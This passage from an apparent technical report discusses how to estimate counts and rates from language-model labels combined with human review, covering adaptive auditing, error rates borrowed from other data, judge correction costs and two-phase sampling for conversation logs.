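Another experiment accepted the machine's most confident labels without review and sampled only the remaining texts. With the looser of two acceptance rules, the accepted labels covered 98% of the dollars, and the nominal 95% intervals contained the true total at most 8% of the time. The accepted labels had few errors, but the intervals made no allowance for them.

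The choice of human reader affected the estimated total more than sampling error did. Totals estimated from a single reader's labels ran from $10.1 billion to $14.0 billion, a range 2.7 times as wide as the sampling interval.

### Audits that stop early

Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*, let people stop reviewing as soon as the estimate is precise enough. Like the financial auditors who use confidence sequences, they can check the interval after every item. Their method works as follows:

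1. Several cheap language models judge each item as it arrives.
2. Software predicts how uncertain the human label is, using the items people have already reviewed.
3. It sends the item to a person with a probability proportional to that uncertainty, and never below a fixed minimum.
4. It combines the human labels with the machine judgments, learning from past items how much to rely on each, and updates the interval.

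They tested their method on simulated data and three public datasets. One dataset contained 10,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two AI models' answers. They used it to estimate how often an AI judge made the same choice as a person, which was about 62% of the time. Their method needed about 870 human labels to get an interval 10 percentage points wide. The strongest alternative at that width, based on *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025), needed about 1,100. The savings were similar for the political leaning of news articles (483 labels instead of 566) and for misinformation in headlines (616 instead of 742).

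In the simulations, Gao and colleagues also tried sending human reviewers the items on which the AI judges disagreed most. This did markedly worse than choosing items uniformly. Judges can all agree on a wrong label, and this rule rarely sends those items to a person.

All three real quantities were between 50% and 65%. An interval 10 percentage points wide spans 100,000 conversations in a log of a million, so these savings provide little evidence about counting a class of 1,000.

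### Error rates borrowed from other data

Measuring a machine's error rates once and reusing them takes less work than reviewing every new sample, but it can fail if the error rates change. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) shows how this can happen when an AI judge decides whether agents have completed their tasks. It cites an earlier analysis in which three judges recognised 84% to 88% of successes in the shortest third of agent runs, but only 18% to 48% in the longest third.

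Suppose a judge passes 80% of successful runs and 10% of failed runs on average. It then grades an agent whose runs are unusually long, and passes only 40% of that agent's successes but still 10% of its failures. If the agent succeeds half the time, the judge passes 25% of its runs. The Rogan–Gladen correction, using the average error rates, estimates the agent's success rate at (25% − 10%)/(80% − 10%), or about 21%.

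Ameur and colleagues compared four agents in a simulation based partly on real data. With error rates taken from other runs, the corrected success rates had average errors of up to 24.5 percentage points, and the method never ranked the four agents correctly in 250 attempts. When people reviewed a random sample of each agent's own runs, the average error was below 0.3 points. The researchers also simulated an analyst who recalculates an ordinary 95% interval after every run. All of the intervals contained the true rate in only 53.5% of the simulations, compared with 99.5% for a confidence sequence, which was wider.

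Even a current random sample can mislead if the staff use one correction for two groups they want to compare. Mozer shows that the shared correction cancels out when one group's estimate is subtracted from the other's, so any gap between the machine's errors in the two groups remains, however many labels people add. Suppose the log contains 900 bad conversations in each of two months, but the machine counts 1,500 in the first and 1,000 in the second because a new model phrases its answers differently. If the staff pool the reviews, they subtract the average overcount of 350 from each month and report a fall from 1,150 to 650. Correcting each month separately would give about 900 for both.

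*"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) found a similar problem in online forums. The machine's mistakes depended on a comment's wording and its place in the conversation, so its labels suggested that addressing somebody as "you" made arguments escalate. Correcting for the machine's measured error rates did not remove this false pattern. The paper recommends using the machine to choose which comments people read and basing the estimate on the human labels.

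### Is the machine worth correcting?

In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) compared direct human review with using an AI judge. They used two multiple-choice benchmarks, where they already knew every correct answer and could simulate thousands of audits.

For direct review, a model's answers were grouped by its stated confidence. GPT-5.5 answered 80.5% of the questions on one benchmark correctly. A simple random sample of 200 answers would have given a typical error of about 2.8 percentage points in the estimated accuracy. Dividing 200 labels among the groups in proportion to their size reduced the error to 2.46 points. Labeling equal numbers from each group raised it to 4.56 points, because the model was very confident about most answers and too many of the labels went to the smaller groups.

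They then asked whether measuring an AI judge's error rates, so that the judge could grade everything else, would take fewer human labels than estimating a model's accuracy directly. It did for only 6 of the 56 combinations of model and judge on the first benchmark, and for none on the second. Claude Sonnet 5 was right 84% of the time when it judged GPT-5.5's answers, but measuring its error rates would have taken about four times as many human labels as estimating GPT-5.5's accuracy directly.

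The cost of running the judge reduces the savings further. In the six favourable combinations, using the judge saved money overall only if a human label cost more than a threshold, which ranged from about $0.09 to $21.55. Choi and colleagues left out the cost of finding enough wrong answers to measure the judge's false positives. They also tested a Rogan–Gladen correction. A difference estimator with a well-chosen λ does at least as well as ignoring the judge, except for the error in estimating λ.

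### The cost of a new class

When a new category is defined, the company can reread the sample it already has or have a machine label the whole log. Either way, people have to review some conversations using the new definition.

The next table uses class C, whose members all have low risk scores. The machine is again assumed to flag 90% of members and 0.1% of other conversations. The old sample has the 400/300/300 split.

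| Method | Machine reads | People read | Standard deviation for class C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reread the old sample | nothing | 1,000 | 1,732 |
| Run the machine, correct it with the old sample | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1,739 |
| Run the machine, then review 500 flagged and 500 unflagged conversations | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 450 |

Labeling the conversations by machine costs about $490. This is very worthwhile if people then review a new sample chosen using the machine's labels, but a waste of money if the company corrects the labels with the old sample, which contains too few of the low-scoring conversations where nearly all the mistakes are. Reviewers spend 83 hours either way. Long agent transcripts would cost far more to process.

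For a much larger log, the machine can label a sample instead of every conversation. At the same price, labelling a billion conversations would cost about $490,000 for every new class, while labelling a random million would cost $490. People could then review 1,000 of that million. Survey statisticians call this two-phase sampling. If the class makes up 0.1% of the log, labelling only a million conversations adds a relative error of about 3%. The human correction already has a relative error of 45%, so the combined error is 45.1%. A company with $490,000 to spend would get a much better estimate from more human reviews than from machine labels for the whole log.

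If the company deletes the log, it can later reread only the stored sample. If its privacy rules allow, it should keep a large random sample for machines to label later, as well as the small sample that people have read.
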